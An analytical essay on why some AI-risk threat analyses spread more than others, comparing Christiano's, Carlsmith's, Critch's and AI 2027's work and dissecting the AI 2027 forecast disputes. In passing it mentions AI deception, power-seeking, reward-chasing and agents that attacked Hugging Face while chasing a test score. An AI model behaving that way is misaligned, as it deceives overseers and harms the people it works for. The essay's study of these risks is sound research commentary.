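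Later documents support the same conclusion. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour as the three kinds of threat on which there is consensus. Autonomous behaviour is fairly close to Part II, but nothing on the list resembles Part I. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, name structural risks as one of four areas of risk from AGI, but concentrate on technical approaches to misuse and misalignment.

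However, a different count reverses the result. When developers train a chatbot on people's approval, they substitute something easy to measure for something hard to measure, which is the problem Part I describes. Of the 80 company safety papers that Delaney and colleagues collected, 31 were about making better use of human feedback and three were about power-seeking. Part I leads by about ten to one if the 31 count as work on it, but has almost nothing if only work on police forces, markets and legislatures counts. Neither count measures the essay's influence, because Christiano wrote that none of its concerns were new, and he had helped develop training on human feedback two years earlier.

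The two counts are compatible if companies worked on the parts of either story that can be studied in a single model. They studied how a chatbot can win approval without being helpful, but didn't study the same problem in a police force.

Comparing the two halves of one post rules out more explanations than any other comparison in the field. The author's standing, the timing and a stated probability can't explain why the halves were taken up differently. Format can explain it only if a sudden collapse is more memorable than a slow decline. Testability, fit with company research and whether a single actor could act on the analysis all remain possible explanations, but they predict the same result, so this comparison can't distinguish between them.

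The amount of existing evidence doesn't explain the choice either, because researchers guided by it would have started with Part I. *Threat Model Literature Review*, DeepMind's longer account of the ten threat models, lists as a strength of Part I that similar failures already happen in science and social media, and as a weakness of Part II that evidence of power-seeking in machine learning systems was limited.

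A critic raised roughly this point with the DeepMind team, asking why they favoured a story with so many steps when training on human approval already rewards deceptive behaviour directly. One team member gave two reasons. He thought a catastrophe involving deliberate deception was about twenty times more likely than a misalignment catastrophe without it. He also thought deliberate deception gave researchers something to work on, because an AI that deceives people on purpose must in some sense know that its designers wouldn't approve, and researchers could try to extract that knowledge. The first reason is a judgement that the argument was better, while the second matches the testability explanation.

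The comparison between the essay's two parts is imperfect. Christiano's later comments imply that he pictured power-seeking systems in Part I too, and the DeepMind team deliberately analysed a version of Part I without them. Hubinger and colleagues also analysed the idea behind Part II in technical detail three months after the essay, and Part I had no equivalent analysis that year.

### Two pairs with more differences

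Carlsmith and Critch both published in spring 2021, long before ChatGPT, and neither gave a particular organisation a task. Only Carlsmith gave a probability and broke his argument into premises. He also wrote at greater length and worked for a foundation that funded much of the field.

Researchers probably took up Carlsmith's report more than Critch's essay, but there is little direct evidence. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, gives seven examples of threat modelling, including Carlsmith's report but not Critch's essay. This is only one list, and the institute may have been more likely to include Carlsmith because it has many philosophers and he trained as one.

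Comparing Carlsmith's analysis with Critch's counts slightly against the testability explanation. The DeepMind reviewers praised Carlsmith's premises for helping people find where they disagree, but complained that his report makes it hard to come up with concrete research questions. If his analysis was taken up more than Critch's, it was probably not because it suggested more experiments. His numerical estimate could have helped, but so could the report's structure, its length or his employer.

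*Gradual Disempowerment* and *AI 2027* came out within about ten weeks of each other in early 2025, and neither gave a probability of catastrophe. *AI 2027* had a story, an insider author and a publicity campaign, and it soon reached Vance. But *Gradual Disempowerment* had an academic follow-up by March, before *AI 2027* appeared. That follow-up, Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), argued in line with the earlier paper's thesis that people who rely on AI could lose skills such as critical thinking and social care. Which document did better depends on whether success is measured by attention or by follow-up research.

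| Pair | Roughly the same | Different | What the pair can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's Part II and Part I | Author, date, format, no probability | Kind of danger, how dramatic the ending is | Testability, company fit, single-actor actionability, vividness, quality of the argument |
| Carlsmith and Critch | Season, no assigned task | Probability, structure, length, employer, kind of danger | Nearly everything except timing |
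| *AI 2027* and *Gradual Disempowerment* | Season, no probability | Format, publicity, insider author, kind of danger | Nearly everything except timing and probability |

In all three pairs, the analysis that locates the danger in identifiable AI systems or one company did better on at least one measure. No other difference appears in all three. But if a coin toss had decided each pair, the same side would still have won all three one time in four, and counting a win on any measure makes such a pattern more likely. The pairs also aren't independent, since Kulveit and colleagues build on both Christiano's essay and Critch's other work.

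Cases where an analysis has some but not all of testability, company fit and single-actor actionability would be more informative, but there are few of them. A single lab can create a model organism of misalignment and get clear results, yet the work is commercially awkward, and it accounted for one of the 80 company papers. Company fit predicts that low count better than testability does. A single lab could also work on deceptive alignment, but it was missing from OpenAI's framework at the end of 2023, when there was no good way to measure it. Testability seems to explain that omission better. Each of these is a single case with its own complications.

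### Twelve cases and seven explanations

An obvious remedy is to compare more analyses. Suppose someone collects six that succeeded and six that failed, and finds that five of the successes and one of the failures tell a vivid story. That looks like strong support for vividness as the explanation.

If vividness made no difference, all 924 ways to choose which six of the twelve documents succeed would be equally likely. In one of them, all six vivid documents succeed. In another 36, five vivid documents succeed, because any of the six vivid documents could be the one that fails and any of the six dry ones could succeed in its place. So at least five vivid documents would succeed by chance in 37 of the 924 cases, or about 4% of the time.

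If a feature that has no effect on uptake has a 4% chance of fitting the cases by luck, a fit would be decent evidence for vividness if vividness were the only explanation on offer. With seven explanations, an analyst can check seven features and write about whichever one fits. If the features are independent and none affects uptake, the chance that at least one fits anyway is 1 − 0.96⁷, or about 25%.

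| Successes among the six documents with the feature | Chance for one useless feature | Chance for at least one of seven |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 | 28% | 90% |
| At least 5 | 4% | 25% |
| All 6 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

An analyst may also be ready to explain the opposite result. They could say that long documents do badly because readers lack patience, or that they do well because length makes them look thorough. Counting both directions raises the 25% to about 44%.

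In practice the features aren't independent. Documents that suggest a test also tend to be ones a single lab can act on. This overlap makes a false alarm somewhat less likely, but it also means that when one feature appears to explain uptake, several others will appear to as well.

A small sample can also miss a feature that matters. Suppose vividness raises a document's chance of success from 30% to 70%, which would be a very large effect. If six of twelve documents succeeded, at least five of those six would be vivid only about 42% of the time. Someone who required that pattern before accepting that vividness matters would usually reject a true explanation.

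### Famous cases and hindsight

These calculations all assume that somebody chose the twelve documents fairly and described them without knowing how widely each had been taken up. Most comparisons of AI risk analyses, including the comparison of ten documents here, meet neither condition.

People usually start from documents they have heard of. The DeepMind team says it focused on the most popular writings, which made sense for finding research projects but would be a poor way to learn what makes writing popular. Suppose there are 160 vivid analyses and 40 dry ones, and 5% of each kind succeed, giving eight vivid successes and two dry ones. Anyone who studies only these ten will find that 80% are vivid and may advise authors to write stories, although vividness made no difference. They can see the mistake only by counting how many of the 190 failures were also vivid, and those failures are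 difficult to find because hardly anyone mentions them.

Knowing the result also changes how people describe a document. At 165 pages, *Situational Awareness* could be called comprehensive or unreadable, and its success makes "comprehensive" the natural choice. If *AI 2027* had drawn little attention, people might now say that frivolous details, such as its burrito-ordering assistants, put serious readers off.

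Testability is especially easy to misjudge in hindsight. In 2026, Part II of Christiano's essay looks like an obvious subject for experiments, since researchers have trained deceptive models and caught others sabotaging code. Someone assessing it in March 2019 would have found no such experiment and no suggestion for one. It became easier to test partly because people who already took it seriously spent years inventing tests. A comparison that describes both halves of the essay as they look today would therefore mistake a result of uptake for its cause. An assessor needs to describe each document as it stood when it was published.

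### Perhaps the better arguments won

A simpler explanation than any of the seven is that some analyses are better reasoned than others and readers noticed. Researchers spend their careers looking for holes in arguments, and they have little reason to waste years on a threat model they think is wrong, so their choices should be some evidence of quality.

The structural analyses have weaknesses that could explain why companies used them less. On Part I, the DeepMind reviewers noted that a society chasing bad measures may not be much worse than one with ordinary corrupt officials, and that people might use AI to improve their own reasoning. They also reported that commenters thought Critch's story depends on ordinary misalignment. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that in *Gradual Disempowerment* all the feedback makes the problem worse and nobody mounts serious opposition. Historically,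 people have gone on strike, formed parties and fought over much smaller changes. This criticism appeared in August 2026, so it can't have put off readers in 2025, but some of them may have thought of it themselves.

People tend to infer an argument's quality from its success. Avoiding circular reasoning therefore requires a measure of merit that is separate from uptake, and a survey from August 2020 comes close to providing one. It asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and a catch-all. Of the 135 people who received it, 75 answered. The scenarios included both parts of Christiano's essay and the sudden takeover that most people remember from *Superintelligence*. The median probability for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, yet the takeover scenario had received far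 more scrutiny than the others.

If uptake followed plausibility, the five scenarios should have received similar attention, because experts' median estimates for them were similar. But the experts disagreed a great deal, and for every scenario at least one gave an estimate of 70% or more. The takeover scenario was also older, so authors had had longer to write about it, and 69% of respondents said they had come to find it less likely since entering the field. It may have received attention early on because it seemed more plausible then, and authors may have kept writing about it out of habit.

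Popularity and later judgement seem to be only loosely related on LessWrong. In *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results*, about the site's review of its 2018 posts, a reader found a correlation of about 0.36 between the points each post had received and its score in the retrospective vote, so points accounted for roughly 13% of the variation in vote scores. Some of the voters had presumably also given the posts points, which would make the two measures agree more than independent ones would. The posts also covered many subjects besides AI.

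A better test would have people rate arguments they had never seen. An editor would first remove the names and rewrite each argument to the same length and in the same plain style. Philosophers and engineers from outside the field would then rate the arguments, looking for missing steps and false premises. Researchers could then check whether the ratings predicted uptake. Famous arguments would be hard to disguise, so the test would work best with obscure arguments or new, unpublished ones.

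Another way to judge an analysis's merit is to compare any predictions it makes with events. An accurate analysis that nobody read would count against the merit explanation, as would an inaccurate one that was widely used. Scoring the predictions would take care, though. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for help with a test, and chasing a score is the kind of failure that Part I starts from. But they did it through a coordinated break-in, which looks more like Part II. A judge who favored either part could easily count the attack as support for it.

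### Studies that could separate the explanations

The most useful study would cover every analysis from a fixed period, including those that nobody read. Researchers might search forums, journals and think-tank websites for anything published from 2019 to 2021 that fits a written definition. Assistants would remove names, dates and reader scores. Two people would independently record features of each text, such as whether it gives a probability, suggests a test or names an actor. A separate team that hadn't seen those records would measure each text's uptake at each of the four levels three years after its publication, so that older texts didn't have more time to gain uptake.

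Having two people describe each text matters because careful readers disagree. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, written during an internship at EffiSciences, calls DeepMind's classification of threat models inadequate because it misses differences in the technical causes. High agreement can also be misleading. If two assessors each call half the documents testable, they will agree on 50% of them by chance, so 80% agreement would be only three fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

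The study would have to be large. If 10% of documents without a feature succeed and 20% of those with it do, detecting the difference reliably takes about 400 documents, half with the feature and half without. The LessWrong vote covered 116 posts from a single year, but they included a book review and a parable, so one website might not supply enough relevant documents. Even a perfect survey can't show that a feature causes success, because authors who state probabilities, for example, may also be more careful, better connected or more persistent in promoting their work.

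Experiments can test some of the explanations. To test the effect of including a number, an author with a genuine estimate could write two honest summaries, one with the estimate and one without. The author would send each official one version at random and compare how often each group asked for the full report. If 10% normally ask, detecting a rise to 15% would take about 1,370 people. Congress has 535 members, so an experiment with one person per office could reliably detect the effect only if the number nearly doubled the requests.

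An author-swap study could test more than the effect of an author's standing if a lab employee and an academic jointly wrote an essay, half about gradual danger and half about sudden danger. Each reader would see one half under one of the two names. If the half about sudden danger did better under both names, standing couldn't explain the difference. If the lab employee's name helped only that half, readers might be treating lab experience as relevant to sudden danger but not to gradual danger.

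A foundation could help separate testability from company fit by offering equal funding for experiments on each half of Christiano's essay and having reviewers judge the proposals without knowing the applicants. If many good proposals arrived for Part I, researchers could have tested it all along, and a lack of commercial interest would be a more likely reason for its neglect. If almost none arrived, the problem is probably hard to test regardless of who funds the work.

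Researchers cannot randomly assign frontier labs to delay models, so the best available evidence that an analysis changed a decision may be a record made at the time. Whenever a lab changed its safety policy, the staff responsible could write down which analyses they had read and what they would have done without them. This would still be their own account of their reasons, but they would give it before anyone knew which analyses would become famous.

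## Whether writing for uptake costs accuracy or importance

If studies like these showed that precise dates or frightening endings help an analysis spread, authors would have a reason to use them even where the evidence doesn't support them. A text becomes less accurate when it claims more than its author believes. A field's work becomes less important when its authors choose dangers for how well analyses of them spread instead of how much they matter. Either problem can occur without the other, since a careful report can cover a trivial risk and an essay on extinction can present a 10% chance as a certainty.

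Claiming less than the author believes is also inaccurate, as when policy staff who fear extinction talk to a senator only about cyberattacks.

### How detail misleads

Tversky and Kahneman's experiment about a hypothetical Soviet invasion of Poland is the classic evidence that detail can mislead experts. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, mostly professional analysts, many of whom used scenarios in their work. Each person saw only one version of each question.

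| Event in 1983 | Typical estimate for the event alone | Typical estimate with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | 0.47% (after an invasion of Poland) |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36% (with a dramatic rise in prices) |

The longer description can't be more probable than the shorter one, but Tversky and Kahneman thought that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred than how likely both are together. Suppose an invasion has a 1% chance of happening, and a 40% chance of leading to a break in diplomatic relations if it does. The chance of both is 0.4%, but someone imagining the invasion is thinking of the 40%, which raises their estimate.

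The experiment doesn't show which of the two estimates was wrong. Forecasters who saw only the short version may have forgotten about Poland and guessed too low, in which case the scenario reminded the others of a real possibility. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* applies the finding to futurists, who may produce detailed histories of the future that seem far more plausible than they are, without noticing the problem.

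*AI 2027* includes details that its authors doubted. In the "race" ending, the AI systems use a biological weapon to kill nearly everyone in 2030. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that he puts the chance of a misaligned AI killing everyone below 50%, and that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. He also recalls giving the goal they chose for the AI perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. If the killing and the goal are independent, the scenario would be right about both at most about one time in ten, even in a future where misaligned AI takes over.

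Lifland defends the detail because vague claims are more likely to be true but give readers less to test or argue with. The authors also added a second ending, partly because they worried that a single one would make them look too confident. This is a reasonable defence of the format, but a reader of the "race" ending still sees people die and cannot tell that the authors considered this outcome about as likely as not.

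### The year in the title

The title caused a bigger dispute. When the team started its first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, meaning he thought it equally likely to arrive before or after the middle of that year. By publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The team kept 2027 in the title, which everyone on the team considered the most likely single year or close to it.

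The year a forecaster considers most likely can be well before their median. Suppose someone gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. Their most likely year is 2027, but their median falls in 2029, and they give an 82% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027.

Lifland says the dates stayed mostly the same because moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. An author can quickly change a date in an argument, but changing one in a story with elections, spies and factories means rewriting everything that depends on it. A detailed scenario can therefore fall behind its authors' beliefs before it is published.

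*Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, acknowledged uncertainty about the date in its subtitle, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But Lifland says the title *AI 2027* made people focus on the year more than the authors had expected. He thinks this did some good, because many readers came to believe, correctly in his view, that AGI could arrive soon.

### The curve behind the forecast

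In June 2025, the computational physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, examined the code behind AI 2027's forecast. Part of the forecast extrapolated AI systems' time horizon, which is how long a person needs for the tasks that a system completes half the time. The forecast gave 45% weight to exponential growth, in which every doubling of the time horizon takes equally long, and 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling is quicker than the last.

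The choice of curve matters a great deal. Suppose the horizon is one hour and the first doubling takes six months. Reaching about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes eleven doublings, or five and a half years at a steady rate. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same growth takes under three and a half years. The horizon also becomes infinite after five years on that curve, because infinitely many doublings fit into 60 months.

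titotal argued that the authors had not justified this shape. *The practical value of flawed models*, a largely sympathetic response to the critique, recounts how its author had tried out the code and set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero. Lifland replies that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must go to infinity at some point. That supports a curve which bends upwards eventually, but not one which does so by 2027. He concedes that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape is one of the method's biggest limitations.

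The authors accepted some of the technical objections and corrected their model, and in July 2025 Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections. They rejected the broader claim that such models aren't worth publishing, arguing that theirs made their reasoning visible and that they knew of no better one. Critics answered that a bad model can be worse than none, and one cited the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one.

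titotal also suspected that *AI 2027* spread so well because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous. If so, many readers probably thought the dates in the story came out of the model. Lifland says the timelines forecast came fairly late and mainly explained the authors' reasoning. The model was therefore weaker support for the story than its place on the website suggested.

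### A postponement

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and that his usual answer was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". On 22 November, he and his colleagues added a note near the top of the scenario saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI at publication, that their medians were somewhat later, and that they didn't know exactly when it would arrive.

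In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus treated this as an admission of failure. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had called the scenario fiction from the start. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was furious and felt misled. Marcus's account doesn't show whether Krishnan had ever believed the scenario, but it suggests that a title can make an official trust its authors less even when their caveats were available from the first day.

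Marcus was then overconfident too, claiming that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was". A median forecast of around 2030 still leaves a sizeable chance of AGI before that term ends in January 2029. In the interview with Lifland, recorded in early 2026, he said that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, lists further errors that the press added in January 2026. Some newspapers implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Others exaggerated the change in the forecasts by comparing the old most likely year with a new median, or attributed Lifland's figures to Kokotajlo although the website labelled them correctly. The authors admit that they hadn't displayed their medians very prominently. The history of their forecasts, with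 dates, gives a fairer comparison.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

In the nine months between publication and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Lifland's had moved seven years in the opposite direction while they were writing.

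### The authors mark their own work

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted speed, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

| Prediction for 2025 | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
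| Best score on a coding benchmark by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | By June | By October |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

At 65% of the predicted speed, the transition to superintelligence that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they put it later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030. On this evidence, Kokotajlo's median at publication was a better guide than the year in the title.

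The authors had an interest in the result because they graded their own predictions, but they chose the less flattering of two averages. The mean over individual predictions was 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, so they averaged by category instead. They also disclosed an error in a graph they had published. Progress on long coding tasks was slightly ahead of a central path from their model, but only 66% as fast as the path on the graph.

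The 65% may not last. One author later wrote in a discussion at Second Thoughts that valuations had roughly caught up with the scenario, and the group reported slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The predictions for 2025 were also the easiest to get right. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. So far the grades are evidence about the scenario's schedule, but provide very little evidence about whether AI would turn on people.

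### What survives retelling

Two essays from the communities around AI safety, both based on experience rather than measurement, predicted this kind of trouble. In "You Get About Five Words" (2019), Raymond Arnold argued that anyone who wants thousands of people to act on a message should expect only about five words of it to survive. Kerry Vaughan, who proposed the "fidelity model" (2017), recommended spreading complicated ideas through long conversations, where people can ask questions, and being wary of mass media.

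Press coverage repeated the year 2027 but largely dropped the uncertainty around it. The launch post had said "maybe 2028", but six weeks later the New York Times headlined Douthat's interview "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The following January, the Irish Examiner explained that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors expected a longer wait, but its headline announced a delay to the possible destruction of humanity.

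The message readers take from a scenario can also depend on what they already believe. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* argues that only someone already invested in AI safety would conclude that safety was the scenario's main point. Dozens of experts had commented on drafts and could catch technical mistakes, but they were badly placed to notice that a politician might instead remember what it said about China, because they already knew the intended message.

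### How far to go to persuade

In a 2017 essay, Scott Alexander called methods of persuasion such as rhetoric symmetric, because they work equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. He called methods such as experiments and careful debate asymmetric, because they work better for people who are right. The burrito in the opening of *AI 2027* is symmetric, since it would be just as charming in a foolish forecast. A prediction with a specific date is more asymmetric, because it embarrasses its author if it fails.

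Some writers would use only arguments that deserve to persuade, and accept a smaller audience. titotal is close to this position, and wants a model to have a strong conceptual justification or a good fit with existing data before anyone bases decisions on it. titotal apologises for the length of the critique of *AI 2027*, which had 286 points on a forum, while *AI 2027* had almost a million visitors within weeks. Points and visitors aren't comparable, but a careful correction evidently reaches only a fraction of the people who saw the original. That may be enough if those readers include the people who make the decisions.

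Others would change the tone and order of a text but never its content. *AI 2027* more or less followed this rule: researchers supplied the claims and Alexander wrote the prose. In a comment on *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, someone who worked on the scenario ranks it near the very top among accessible works that try to be compelling only if their claims are true, but admits to being biased. The rule is harder to follow than it sounds, because the year in a title and the choice of which ending readers see first are also content. An author could test a draft by showing outsiders only the title, opening and ending, then asking what they think the author believes.

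A third group thinks cautious wording has failed. Nate Soares argued in 2025 that people should say what they believe about the dangers of AI, and Zvi used that advice as a heading in *AI #123*. On this view, officials who hear a mild tone conclude that the danger is mild. The evidence that hedging failed is weak, since nobody knows how officials would have responded to blunter warnings in the same years. Machine learning researchers in Gates and Burns's pilot disliked an emphasis on extinction, though politicians may react differently.

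Bluntness conflicts with accuracy mainly when authors express more confidence than they have. Yudkowsky and Soares can write that superintelligence would kill everyone because they believe it, but Carlsmith would misrepresent his own estimate if he wrote the same. Hubinger's post after Coxon's resignation was blunt about the coming decade but didn't exaggerate the danger of current models.

Critics face the same temptations as the people they criticise. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* praises the substance of titotal's work but objects to the word "bad" in its title, since readers would have understood without it that titotal disagreed.

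### Crying wolf

Even an honest warning may reduce trust if nothing happens. In an exchange Zvi reprinted, one reader complains that the *AI 2027* team added a delay every time they discussed their timelines, which made it hard to believe they could predict anything. Another replies that a few years' difference doesn't change the message. The complaint and Krishnan's reported anger show that some people react badly to a postponement. Nobody seems to have measured how common that reaction is or whether it affects how people receive the next warning about AI.

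Research on weather warnings is the nearest substitute, and its findings are mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a higher share of recent warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether its residents took shelter. Most residents had little idea how often the warnings were wrong.

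In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants used forecasts and advice to decide whether to treat roads against ice. More false alarms made people somewhat less willing to follow the advice, but giving them the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions. People who see a probability know beforehand that a reasonable warning will sometimes be followed by no ice.

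Tornado warnings come often and prove right or wrong within the hour, so people can learn how far to trust them. A warning about AI may take decades to settle. If the true chance of catastrophe is 10%, an author who says so will be right, but nine times out of ten no catastrophe will happen and many people will call the warning a false alarm. A catastrophe prevented by precautions will also look like a false alarm. The worry about crying wolf is therefore a good reason to state probabilities and avoid unnecessary dates, but a poor reason to keep quiet about a danger the author thinks is real.

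### Dangers that spread badly

The effect on importance is harder to see than the effect on accuracy, because it consists mostly of important work that nobody did. The dispute over dates is a small example. AI Futures Project thinks the speed of the leap from automated coding to superintelligence is at least as important to forecast as the date when it starts, though the speed gets far less attention. Yet the group, which had good reason to correct the errors, devoted its clarification to dates because that was what the newspapers had written about. Communication can also delay research. The group's mid-2026 forecast update came out late partly because its members were rushing to publish a policy plan.

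Some people would respond by putting more effort into analyses that spread badly. If two dangers are equally serious and one has 100 researchers while the other has five, the neglected one probably has more easy discoveries left. If the value of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the number already there, the sixth person on the neglected danger adds about 20 times as much knowledge as the 101st on the popular one. The 2020 survey of AI safety researchers gives this some support, because respondents thought several scenarios were about equally likely although one had received far more scrutiny.

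One objection is that work has no effect if nobody reads it. In the example, if decision-makers are 30 times less likely to use findings about the neglected danger, the extra researcher does more good working on the popular one. Another is that some topics are neglected because capable people looked at them and found little to do. Anyone who recommends a topic because it is unpopular needs a separate reason to think it important.

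The reply is weaker over longer periods. An analysis with 50 readers can matter if one of them later designs a test or drafts a law, or if a sudden rise in attention creates demand for it. The reply is also based on a fixed chance of being used, but a better format might raise that chance. A foundation could pay one person to study a neglected danger and another to explain the results, so that researchers don't have to choose subjects that will spread well.

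### Keeping the claims and the beliefs together

Separate technical supplements let an author tell a readable story without hiding the assumptions. They worked fairly well for *AI 2027*. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* credits the *AI 2027* authors with being open to criticism, and an outsider could find the model's faults only because they had published the code. But most readers never open a supplement, so the story itself should state whether its dates came from the model or were chosen before the model was built.

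Stating medians next to the most likely year would have prevented much of the trouble over the title. Authors could also write that they expect, for example, AGI by the end of 2027 in 30 out of 100 futures, because counting cases helps people reason. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men were in each group, 25% made the mistake. Kahneman and Tversky later argued against the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), that people make large systematic errors about frequencies too, so counting cases would reduce the problem but not remove it.

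Corrections are most useful when they are dated and appear on the page people visit. The note on *AI 2027* meets both conditions, but it came more than seven months after publication, when headlines had already fixed the year in people's minds and it was too late to correct the title. The group named its 2026 policy plan *AI 2040* after a year that is a target, not a forecast, but someone who sees only the title can't tell.
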